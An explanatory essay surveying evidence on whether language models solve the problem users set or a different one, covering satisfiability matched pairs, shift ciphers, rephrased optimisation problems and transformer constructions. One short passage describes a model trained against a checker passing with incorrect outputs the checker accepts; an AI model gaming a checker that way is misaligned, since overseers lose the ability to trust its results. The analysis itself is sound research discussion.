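# Do language models solve the problem their users set, or a different one? Checking, finding and the evidence from seven tasks

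## What the claim says, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. People also use these models to solve problems such as logical formulas, sums and mazes, and they usually assume that the model works on the problem as mathematics defines it. Research in machine learning, cognitive science and complexity theory (the study of how much work problems require) gives reasons to doubt that assumption. The model may compute something else that agrees with the intended problem most of the time. It may produce an answer that fits the usual inputs or one that some checker accepts, or it may check a proposed answer when the user wanted it to search for one. No single text contains the whole claim. Its parts come from different authors, who do not all mean the same thing by "a different problem".

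Suppose a user asks a model whether this formula has a solution:

F = (a or b) and (not-a or c) and (not-b or not-c) and (not-a or not-c) and (b or c)

The letters a, b and c each take the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). Each bracket is a clause, which holds if at least one of its two parts is true. A solution is an assignment of values that makes all five clauses hold. The model correctly replies "yes", but that reply carries only one bit, and many procedures could produce it. One is a rule based only on length. If most short formulas in the usual material have solutions, the rule could be to answer "yes" to any formula with fewer than six clauses. Changing the b in the last clause to an a makes the clause (a or c) and gives a new formula, G, which has no solution. G has as many variables, clauses and negations as F, so the length rule still gives "yes", which is now wrong.

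Experiments suggest that this is more than a logical possibility. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) reports that models did worse in the hard region of the problem space, "where statistical features are largely absent". This pattern would appear if the models' answers depended on such features. It would also appear if a model ran a sound solver but ran out of working time on hard formulas, so falling accuracy alone does not show what a model computes.

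### Deciding, finding and checking

A computational problem is a relation that assigns each valid input x a set of correct outputs, Y(x). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, likewise pairs each problem with its set of correct solutions. A solver maps a problem to a proposed solution, and a verifier maps a problem and a proposed solution to 0 or 1. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) builds the set from the problem's conditions, counting an answer as correct if it satisfies all of them. For example, F has three variables and therefore eight possible assignments. Each of its five clauses rules out two assignments, and together they rule out seven, leaving only a=0, b=1, c=0.

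A model solves the problem if its output belongs to Y(x) for every valid input x. Since models often pick their words at random from a probability distribution, the usual requirement is only that this holds with high probability. The definition places no conditions on the steps between input and output.

Three different tasks attach to the same formula:

| Task | Input | Required output | On F | On G |
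|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | a formula | yes or no | yes | no |
| Finding | a formula | a solution, or "none" | a=0, b=1, c=0 | none |
| Checking | a formula and an assignment | accept or reject | accept a=0, b=1, c=0; reject the other seven | reject all eight |

Finding the solution of F by hand takes a small search. Setting a=1 forces c=1 by the second clause, and the fourth clause, (not-a or not-c), then fails. Setting a=0 instead forces b=1 by the first clause and c=0 by the third, and the fifth clause holds. This search backtracks once, whereas checking a candidate requires no backtracking. Given a=1, b=0, c=1, a checker reads the clauses in order, finds that the first three hold and the fourth does not, and rejects the candidate without needing to know the true solution. The rejection does not settle whether F has a solution, and in this case F does have one.

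For formulas, a perfectly reliable decider can also be used to find a solution, with one question per variable. If F has a solution, we ask whether it still has one with a=1, keep a=1 if the answer is yes, set a=0 if it is no, and go on to the next variable. A checker helps much less because, without further ideas, we have to try candidates until one passes, which can take up to eight tries for three variables and more than a billion for thirty.

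Complexity theory classifies such tasks by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the decision problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the decision problems whose "yes" answers have certificates. A certificate, or witness, is a short string that a polynomial-time procedure can use to confirm the "yes". If the right answer is "no", the procedure rejects every string. The assignment a=0, b=1, c=0 is a certificate for F. G has no certificate, since all eight assignments fail. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

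The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time procedure for any one of them could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) proposes such problems as tests for language models and calls them "difficult to solve, easy to verify". Satisfiability with three parts to a clause, the test bed of *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), is NP-complete. F illustrates the terms but is not an example of a hard formula, because it has only two parts to a clause and a polynomial-time procedure exists for formulas of that kind.

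Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. *Hallucination Stations* (2025) gives the example of a salesman's round trip through n cities. The obvious way to confirm that a proposed route is the shortest is to compare it with every other route, and the number of routes grows factorially with n. If the question is only whether some route is shorter than 500 kilometres, such a route is itself a certificate, because adding up its distances confirms the answer. Similarly, a short certificate can show that a logical formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a kind of certificate that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula.

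### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token in one forward pass, in which a fixed number of layers transform the long lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The number of layers is the same for a two-digit sum as for a formula with a thousand clauses, so there is a limit to what the model can compute in a single pass.

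The last layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a text that begins "I wrote a", where a trained model should assign a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". During training, the model receives real passages, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual next word more probable. During use, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

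A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer and then reads back as input. In the notation of *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a question Q leads to reasoning tokens R and then to answer tokens A, and the probability of each answer token depends on Q, R and the answer tokens so far. The same next-token rule generates R and A, but writing R first gives the model many more passes and a place to keep intermediate results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces the technique to prompting experiments in 2022 and identifies OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as the first model specially trained to use it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes the two stages of training for such reasoning models. The model first learns to predict the next token in text from the web, and reinforcement learning then pushes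 it towards outputs that earn a reward. In that paper's experiments, a small network that went through both stages predicted the parity of 50 bits (whether the number of ones is odd) better than a network with next-token training alone.

### Four readings of "a different problem"

The intended problem is the relation the user has in mind. The implemented function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, or to output probabilities, that the trained model computes. People who say that a model solves a different problem may be referring to any of four discrepancies, one of which is not a difference in the problem being solved.

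The two may agree on only some inputs. A shortcut is a procedure that gives correct answers on the usual inputs but fails on other valid inputs of the same problem. The length rule that answered "yes" to both F and G is a shortcut. A high score on the usual inputs doesn't rule out a shortcut, but testing the model on an input like G can reveal one. A model that uses a shortcut may still do very well on what complexity theorists call a distributional problem, which is a problem together with a probability distribution over its inputs, but the user asked about this particular formula, not about formulas on average.

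A model trained against a checker, such as a test suite or an answer key, can pass by solving the problem or by producing an incorrect output that the checker accepts. Similarly, a landlord can pass a hurried damp inspection by drying out the wall or by painting over it. The model satisfies the relation "the checker accepts this output", which may be looser than "this output is correct". For example, a checker that read only the first three clauses of F would accept a=1, b=0, c=1. To expose this discrepancy, a tester looks for outputs on which the checker and the definition disagree.

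The model may also check answers when the user wanted it to find one. A pupil who cannot solve an equation can still pass a multiple-choice exam by putting each option into the equation and ticking the one that fits, but would be stuck without the options. The corresponding test for a model withholds the candidate answers. The distinction between checking and finding is not sharp, because a checker with a supply of guesses can find the answer slowly by testing each one. For F, eight guesses are enough, so the distinction hardly matters. It matters when there are far more possible answers than anyone could try.

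Finally, two people may work out 47 + 99 differently. One adds the digits in columns and carries; the other adds 100 and takes away 1. Both get 146, and they will agree on every pair of whole numbers. Nobody would say that the second person solved something other than addition, and the definition of a problem supports that judgement, since it relates inputs to outputs and is silent about steps. If a model's outputs are correct on all valid inputs, it solves the intended problem, however odd its procedure. (Where a problem has several correct outputs, two solvers may even give different ones and both be right.)

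An unusual mechanism inside a network is therefore not evidence for the claim by itself. It becomes evidence when we can use it to predict particular inputs on which the network gives wrong outputs, in which case the mechanism is a shortcut. A tester who sees only correct answers on a finite list of inputs cannot tell a shortcut from an unusual but sound procedure. To tell them apart, the tester has to choose more revealing inputs or look inside the network.

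### Two senses of "verification-like"

The idea that language models are closer to verifiers than to solvers is appealing partly because "verifying" can mean two things. The first, token scoring, is assigning a score to each candidate for the next token. Every language model does this in a forward pass, and multiplying the scores along a text gives a score for a whole proposed answer. The second, solution testing, is accepting a proposed solution to a problem if it satisfies the stated conditions and rejecting it if it does not. Unlike token scoring, this isn't built into every model, so an experimenter has to show it task by task.

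Suppose a text contains F and then "a=0, b=1, c=". The model assigns a probability to 0 and a probability to 1. These probabilities test the solution only if they depend on the clauses in the right way. With F as it stands, 0 must get the higher probability because of the clause (not-b or not-c). If the user changes that clause to (not-b or c), 1 must get the higher probability. Next-token training doesn't guarantee this. A model could favour 0 merely because 0, 1, 0 is a familiar alternation, and it would then complete the correct solution without using the clauses. The probabilities could also reflect a real evaluation of the clauses, if the network has learned to perform one.

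McCoy and colleagues recorded a case in which score and test gave different results, using a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They took ordinary sentences, swapped one word in each so that the sentence stayed grammatical but became improbable, and encoded the result with a shift of 13. The correct decoding of one message contained the phrase "names were chanted", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Over the whole set, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. Anyone can test a decoding letter by letter, and the more probable sentences fail that test.

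Engineers who want solutions tested usually add a separate component to do it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) divides the job between a search algorithm that generates candidate solutions and a verifier that evaluates them. An early system of this kind, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), used a second, separately trained model to estimate the probability that a candidate solution to a given problem was correct. The system generated 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest score.

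How well present models test solutions without such help is an empirical question, and published papers disagree somewhat about it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, describe a widespread belief that models can criticise and improve their own solutions. *Asking LLMs to Verify First* assumes that a model checks an answer more easily than it generates one, on the grounds that most people believe P and NP differ. This is weak support, because the P-versus-NP question concerns how the work of the best possible procedure grows over all inputs, and it implies nothing about what a particular trained network does well. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports the opposite, a "remarkable mismatch" between strong problem solving and poor verification in the models of the time, though it adds that suitable instructions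 made accurate verification possible.

### The training-task argument

The best-known reason to expect a gap between the intended problem and the implemented function comes from *Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues (preprint September 2023, final version in PNAS October 2024). Autoregression is the technical name for next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues draw an analogy with biology. Human backs ache partly because the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, and a system shaped by one task may likewise show traces of it when people use it for another. Predicting those traces requires knowing what problem the system had to solve during training. A language model had to predict the next word in Internet text, with the means available to a neural network.

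A short calculation turns this into predictions. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is, by Bayes' rule, looking for the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher with a known shift, the first factor is zero for every decoding except the correct one, so the second factor, the probability of the output as text, should not matter. But a network estimates the first factor imprecisely. Several wrong decodings keep a little probability, and the second factor favors the more probable texts among them. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted higher accuracy when the correct answer is probable text and when the task is common on the Internet. They expected the probability of the input to matter less often.

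Experiments on five models from 2023 and 2024 supported this. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable one. How common the task was had a larger effect. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common on the Internet, and below 3% on each of the other 22. The rule "move every letter back by n" covers all 25 shifts, so GPT-4 was not applying that rule in these tests. When it failed, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including Hamlet's soliloquy in place of a sentence about a university professor.

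These results support the different-inputs reading, for those models and under those conditions. The paper claims only that some cases are harder for language models than others. The models were asked to answer without a chain of thought. Prompting GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy, but the accuracy still depended on probability. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which suggests a more general procedure. The training task alone also doesn't show which problem a model solves. The paper notes that a model can learn arithmetic from texts that contain lines like "17 + 34 = ", where the surest way to predict the next token is to add. On some inputs, then, training on next-word prediction favours solving the intended problem.

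Later studies tested whether written reasoning removes the effect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, encoded words from five bands of probability with all 25 shifts and found that chains of thought improved accuracy considerably but left it far from perfect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, then gave some of the original tasks to o1-preview. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly vanished, but it returned on harder items. For instance, when every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

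Other reasoning models show a similar mixture. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), QwQ-32B failed on messages made of random nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded its test message correctly, although the objection that the output "does not make sense in English" recurred in its chain of thought. When asked to encode a text with a shift of 3, it wrote correct intermediate steps but a wrong final answer. Probability may not explain every such error. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models could reliably count one word in a paragraph but did much worse at counting several at once, and it attributes such failures to small slips that add up over many steps.

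Two papers from 2026 examine the preference for probable outputs more directly, though neither repeats the cipher tests on a current reasoning model. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters support no shift over any other, yet each model favoured certain shifts. In Rashid (2026), GPT-5.1 received texts in an unknown cipher and had to name the underlying language. It consistently answered English for Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French. Both results show a strong prior, but they do not show that a prior overrides clear evidence in newer models, because the input in these tests does not plainly determine the answer the way it does for a shift cipher with a known shift.

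Researchers still disagree about how widely the argument applies. According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University's working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, something between pattern matching and reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that well-known negative results from Apple came from a training quirk in obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The researchers interviewed on both sides accepted that the newest commercial models may not share the failures of smaller, open ones.

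The verification version of the claim, that models check where they should search, has a much shorter history. Its nearest explicit statement is in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher: "What distills is memorization and verification, not search." A short search found no earlier statement, though one may exist. Patel wrote programs for nine kinds of puzzle, turned their steps into text and trained a model with 30 billion parameters to imitate them. The hard case was a form of cryptarithm, in which symbols replace the digits of several equations and the solver has to try out possibilities and backtrack. Patel's program solved 71% of these puzzles. After training on the written-out search, the model solved between 1% and 7%. When Patel revealed which symbol stood for which digit, so that the answer could be derived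 directly, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. The puzzles came from a competition whose winning entry avoided search altogether. Its model memorised a catalogue of 4,205 candidate patterns for the cryptarithms and checked them in its written text.

Patel's sentence is only about what a model can learn by imitating a program, not about what language models do in general. The failed runs are also evidence against reading "verification" as solution testing. The model's arithmetic was correct on at least 97% of lines, but it decided correctly whether to keep or drop a possibility only 16% to 57% of the time. In one transcript it computed that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the required digit, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched.

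## Satisfiability: deciding a formula or guessing from its surface

The length rule that gave "yes" for both F and G was invented, but a real rule of the same kind works much better on random formulas. It uses only the number of clauses and the number of variables. A model that relied on it would score well on most collections of random formulas, and its accuracy would even drop where proper solvers need the most computation.

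### Clause density and the threshold

A formula's clause density is its number of clauses divided by its number of variables. F has five clauses and three variables, so its density is about 1.67. Experimenters usually make test formulas by fixing the number of variables, N, and drawing clauses at random. In random 3-SAT, each clause has three literals, each of which is a variable or its negation.

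A clause with three literals fails for exactly one of the eight settings of its variables, so it rules out an eighth of all assignments. At density d, a random formula therefore has on average

2^N × (7/8)^(d × N)

solutions. Above a density of about 5.19 this average shrinks towards zero as N grows, so large formulas almost never have a solution there. The actual change happens earlier, near 4.26. Between the two values, a few formulas have so many solutions that they keep the average high while most formulas have none. For large N, nearly every formula below 4.26 is satisfiable and nearly every formula above it is unsatisfiable. Researchers call this sudden change a phase transition.

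A solver's workload peaks at about the same density. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ran the solver MiniSat on random formulas with 75 variables and counted how often it had to choose a value to try. The count was low at low densities, peaked near 4.26 and then fell. Formulas with few clauses have plenty of solutions, and those with many clauses lead to contradictions early. In between, the solver has to work through many partial assignments before it finds a rare solution or establishes that none exists.

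A model that answers "satisfiable" whenever the density is below 4.26 and "unsatisfiable" otherwise will almost always be right far from the threshold but do about as well as chance near it. Its accuracy would dip where the solver's workload peaks, so an observer could easily mistake the dip for a sign that the model was reasoning through hard problems. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* reports such a dip for GPT-4, whose accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold when it had to supply a solution. The paper attributes the better results elsewhere to statistical features of the formulas. A sound solver that ran short of time would show the same dip, so a tester needs formulas whose density doesn't predict the answer.

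### An earlier case: counting the rules

A network can learn a surface rule even when it has the capacity to learn the correct procedure. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this with an easier logic problem in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). Each example lists some facts about a person, some rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and a query, which is true if it follows from the facts and rules. A simple procedure solves every example. It applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing changes. The depth of an example is roughly the number of rounds this takes, which ranged from 0 to 6 in the study.

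The network was BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text and classifies it in one pass, without writing any steps. The researchers first set BERT's parameters by hand so that it ran the correct procedure, one round per layer, which showed that the network was large enough for the task. They then trained BERT on examples generated in two ways. In the first, they picked the facts and rules and then computed which answers followed. In the second, they decided which statements should be true and then picked facts and rules to match. Each method can produce every example in the problem space.

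BERT trained on rules-first examples scored at least 95.5% on new examples of the same kind at every depth, but 57.3% on answers-first examples of depth 6, little better than guessing. When trained on answers-first examples instead, it scored at least 99% on that kind but 53% on rules-first examples of depth 2. Training on a mix of the two sets did not reliably fix the problem, as accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% on examples generated by a slightly altered version of the answers-first method.

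The number of rules was part of the explanation. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so examples with many rules tend to have the answer "true". That was the answer for half of the rules-first examples with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. When Zhang, Li and colleagues removed this correlation from most of the training data, accuracy on the deepest answers-first examples rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. The improvement shows that BERT had used the number of rules, but its modest size shows that BERT had used other clues too. Removing them all was impractical, because balancing three features at once, for a single combination of values, would have required at least 56 times as many examples.

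This clearly supports the different-inputs reading, because the problem is the same under both methods and the hand-built parameters show that the model has enough capacity. It doesn't show what happens in larger models that write out steps before answering.

### Matched pairs

Adding a clause to a formula can only remove solutions, so the number of clauses gives some information about whether the formula is satisfiable. Zhang, Chen and Chen studied 12 language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. They first gave the models 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy was close to 100% at a density of 3.5 and close to 0 at 5.0 and above.

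These models must have used a cruder shortcut than the density rule, which would have switched their answers to "unsatisfiable" above the threshold. The exceptions were GPT-5, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's reasoning model and, oddly, GPT-3.5. GPT-5 was the only one whose share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as density rose, though it fell later and more gradually than the true share. GPT-5 could have produced that curve by solving some of the formulas or by using density as a loose guide.

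The bias may arise because a single assignment is enough to justify "satisfiable", while "unsatisfiable" usually takes a longer argument. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) separates responses that broke off or repeated themselves from those in which a model completes its reasoning and declares a formula satisfiable although a solver has shown that it is not. If a response of the second kind includes an assignment, that assignment must violate at least one clause, and checking every clause would reveal the error. The bias is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that models check where they should search, because a reliable checker would have rejected the assignment.

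In a second experiment, Zhang, Chen and Chen kept only unsatisfiable formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0. Most random formulas in that range have solutions, so the density rule would give the wrong answer for every formula in this set. The models' accuracy fell as the number of variables grew, sharply from 25 variables on, but it fell less for reasoning models than for the others.

The most revealing test uses pairs of formulas that differ as little as possible. Changing the last clause of F from (b or c) to (not-b or c) gives a new formula, H:

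H = (a or b) and (not-a or c) and (not-b or not-c) and (not-a or not-c) and (not-b or c)

As with F, setting a=1 leads to a contradiction, and setting a=0 forces b=1 and then c=0. But the last clause now requires c=1 whenever b=1, so H has no solution. F and H have the same density and differ in a single negation. Zhang, Chen and Chen built their pairs in the other direction, starting from an unsatisfiable formula and making small edits until MiniSat found a solution. An edit could flip one literal or replace one variable with another or, if neither worked, delete a clause.

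They scored the models by the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs on which a model gives the right verdict for both formulas. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is right about F and wrong about H, so its accuracy is 50% but its ADR is 0. The density rule also gives F and H the same verdict, so it gets no credit for the pair. A model that guesses at random, answering "satisfiable" with probability p for each formula separately, gets both right with probability p × (1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where the ADR is 25%. At p = 0.9 the ADR is 9%, although the accuracy is still 50%. An ADR well above 25% therefore means that the verdicts respond to the edit.

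With 70 pairs at each size, the stronger models' ADR was near 100% on the smallest formulas and fell as the formulas grew. From 25 variables on, models without reasoning training typically had an ADR below 20% and an accuracy of about 50%, as a biased coin would. The older reasoning models had a higher ADR, but their accuracy was also close to 50% at these sizes. GPT-5's ADR was 79% at 25 variables, which no coin or density rule could reach, so it was using the logical content of at least many of these formulas.

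At 50 variables GPT-5's rate was 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. At most about a fifth of the pairs could have had both runs finish, so the 35% must refer to finished runs. It is a poor guide to what GPT-5 would have answered with more time.

The ADR measures only verdicts, and a correct verdict can be a lucky guess. The prompt also asked models that answered "satisfiable" for the value of each variable, which helps show whether they were guessing. Zhang, Chen and Chen report that models with a higher ADR more often gave assignments that satisfied the formula, but they do not quantify the link. They also rewrote the formulas as vertex-cover problems, which ask whether a few points of a network touch all its lines. GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%, although the logical question was the same. The usual translation turns a formula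 of that size and density into a network of more than 300 points, so the drop may reflect length as much as unfamiliarity. Across all models, 75.3% of verdicts agreed between the two versions, but this is weak evidence of a stable method, because a model that always answered "yes" would have perfect agreement.

The contrast with 2-SAT, where every clause has two literals, as in F and H, helps to interpret GPT-5's decline. A clause such as (not-a or c) means "if a, then c", and a polynomial-time procedure can follow chains of such implications. In H, b implies c, and c implies not-b, so b cannot be true. But not-b implies a, a implies c, c implies not-a, and not-a implies b, so b cannot be false either. On 2-SAT pairs, GPT-5's ADR stayed high up to 50 variables, the largest size tested. DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed on almost every pair beyond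 10.

So 50 variables alone are not too many for GPT-5. Its trouble with 3-SAT at that size looks more like a shortage of working time than a switch to a surface rule. The comparison is imperfect because a 2-SAT formula can become unsatisfiable with far fewer clauses, and the 2-SAT texts were probably shorter. For the weaker models, however, the pairs support the different-inputs reading. Their near-constant answer is usually right on the sparse formulas, which are mostly satisfiable, and fails on the rest.

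### Equal density, unequal work

Matched pairs remove density as a clue to the answer. Whether formulas that take a solver more work are also harder for a language model is a separate question. It is difficult to answer with random formulas, because density and the solver's workload change together near the threshold. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) used formulas whose density stays almost the same while the workload changes.

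Each formula describes a network of points joined by lines. Every line is a variable with the value 0 or 1, and the sum of the lines at each point must be odd or even, as the formula specifies. Adding up these sums over all points counts each line twice, so the total must be even. If an odd number of points require an odd sum, the total would have to be odd, so the formula has no solution. This argument is short, but a solver that works by combining clauses cannot use it directly, and how much work the solver must do depends on the shape of the network. For a ladder (two rails joined by rungs), the solver can work along from one end, and the proof stays short. For an expander, a network in which every group of points has many lines leading out of it, the shortest proof of this type grows exponentially with the size of the network.

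Verma measured the workload as the number of dead ends reached by the solver Glucose. At about 60 variables, Glucose met on average 51 times as many dead ends on expanders as on ladders. If solver workload determined what language models find difficult, their accuracy should be higher on ladders. Three models gave these results, each on 60 formulas per row:

| Formulas | Correct verdict | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
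|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder (less solver work) | unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander (more solver work) | unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder minus expander, in points | | +20 | −32 | +17 |
| Random, density about 6 | unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, density about 3 | satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

The gap changes sign from model to model and averages only 1.7 points across all three, well within chance. Neither workload nor density predicted accuracy. At a density of 6, the density rule correctly predicts "unsatisfiable" and the formulas are easy for the solver, yet the models did very badly on them. Llama 4 called every one satisfiable or gave no verdict, but it recognised about half the expanders as unsatisfiable, so it was not giving the same answer to every formula. Mistral scored low on satisfiable formulas because it returned no readable verdict on 58%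 of them, and Verma counted those as errors.

A further experiment comes closer to showing what Llama 3.3 relied on. The pigeonhole formulas state that n + 1 pigeons each get their own hole when there are only n holes, which is impossible. Verma took five of these formulas, for 3 to 7 holes, and made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals, which doesn't change the logical problem. Llama 3.3 judged all five originals correctly but only 6.7% of the renamed versions. Llama 4 was wrong on all five originals and nearly all the renamed versions.

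For Llama 3.3, this strongly supports the different-inputs reading, because a procedure that used only the logical content would have given the same verdict after renaming. The model may have recognised the usual written form of a famous formula. Verma tested this with satisfiable formulas that resemble the pigeonhole ones, and Llama 3.3 wrongly called 19% of them unsatisfiable, against 2% of comparable random formulas. The difference is in the direction this explanation predicts, but it was too small to meet the standard Verma had set for the explanation, and Llama 4 barely showed it.

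The study has limits. None of the three models in the table is a frontier model, and none had to support its verdicts with an assignment. They were also tested only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables. Between about 12 and 24 variables, the solver's workload differed by a factor of roughly 3.5, so the 51-fold difference occurred at sizes on which the models were not tested. Verma also ran a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and counted the tokens it wrote. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, it wrote more on the ladders than on the expanders. With twice the limit and larger formulas, there was no significant difference. This last result does not bear on the claim, because a model whose token count does not follow Glucose's workload may still be solving the same problem by another procedure.

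### The same problem in other words

Restating the whole problem is a larger change than renaming its variables. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) did this in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* for three optimisation problems that are at least as hard as any problem in NP. In graph colouring, the solver must colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two joined points match. In the knapsack problem, the solver must choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In the travelling salesman problem, the solver must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

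Each instance came in a textbook version, everyday versions and an inverted version. One everyday version asks how many birthday parties someone needs if no two former partners may attend the same one, which is graph colouring with friends as points. In inverted colouring, two points that are *not* joined must have different colours. The researchers also changed the network to join exactly those pairs of points that had not been joined before, so the same colouring remains the best answer.

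The table shows the share of small random instances that two models solved optimally. The prompt for GPT-4o included one worked example with a chain of thought, while the prompt for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, included none.

| Problem | Model | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 1% |
| Graph colouring | DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 97% | 38% |
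| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| Knapsack | DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 62% | 67% |
| Round trip | GPT-4o | 37% | 28% | 28% |
| Round trip | DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 23% | 28% |

Duchnowski and colleagues tested whether the inverted colouring results arose because the models solved the textbook problem instead of the one they were given. They counted how many of GPT-4o's failed answers to inverted instances would have been optimal under the textbook rule, and the average over the three problems was only 10%. DeepSeek-R1 named the textbook problem in about 69% of its inverted cases, but it often added that the rule it had been given was different. The models are therefore better described as lacking a dependable method once the familiar one no longer applied directly than as simply missing the inversion.

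One variant of the experiment shows that some errors arise before the search begins. GPT-4o translated each instance into a program for an exact solver, which then did all the searching. Its score still fell from 56% on textbook colouring to about 15% on the inverted version and 12% on the everyday ones. Some of the programs crashed. Where a program ran but gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o had probably stated the wrong problem, since the solver is exact. Translation isn't always the weak point, though. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, GPT-4 reached nearly 100% when it translated menu puzzles into 3-SAT formulas for MiniSat.

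A second comparison uses a fast rule of thumb for colouring, which takes the points with the most connections first and gives each the first colour that fits. The resulting colouring is always valid but not always the best one. On instances chosen because this rule fails on them, GPT-4o's accuracy on textbook colouring dropped from 60% to 25%, while DeepSeek-R1 still scored 98%. GPT-4o's results therefore fit a shortcut of this type reasonably well, but DeepSeek-R1's do not.

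DeepSeek-R1 had a different weakness. The researchers read 100 of its failed attempts, excluding those that used the exact solver, and 93 had reached the token limit without settling on an answer. Unfinished attempts don't show that the model was working on a different problem from the one it was set.

### A transformer that solves formulas

These experiments all tested existing models. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) instead asked what a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, can do in principle. They proved that for any limit on the number of variables and clauses, there is a transformer that correctly decides every 3-SAT formula within that limit, provided it can write intermediate steps.

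The network runs the same kind of search that solved F by hand. It writes down which values it has assumed, which it has deduced and where it has backtracked. It then compares the current values with all the clauses at once, in one pass. For three variables, each clause becomes a list of six numbers, one each for a, b, c, not-a, not-b and not-c. A number is 1 if the clause contains that literal and 0 if it doesn't, so the clause (not-a or c) is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). A second list has a 1 for each literal that the current values have not made false. After the guess a=1, only not-a is false, so this list is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1).

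Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the number of literals that could still make the clause true. Here the sum is 1 and the only literal left is c, so c must be 1. Once the network writes c=1, not-c is false too, and the second list becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The clause (not-a or not-c), which is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), now gives a sum of 0. No literal can make it true, so the network writes a backtracking token and tries a=0.

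Seven layers are enough for this, whatever the limit on variables, but the length of the text grows exponentially in the worst case. For 20 variables, the proven bound is about 42 million tokens. Pan and colleagues built the network and tested it on formulas with densities between 4.1 and 4.4, including pairs that differed in one literal. It made no errors, and on the 20-variable formulas it never used more than 500 tokens. A language-model architecture can therefore solve satisfiability as mathematics defines it, up to a fixed limit on variables.

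Pan and colleagues tested whether training leads a network to such a procedure. They trained small networks, with 70 and 160 million parameters, on 500,000 written-out searches. On new formulas of the sizes used in training, between 86% and 99% of the searches the networks wrote contained no wrong step, and at least 99% of their verdicts were correct. The verdicts were this accurate even when the test formulas came from a different sampling method, a test that BERT failed in 2022. The later networks had two advantages over BERT, since they could write out steps and their training data showed them which steps to write.

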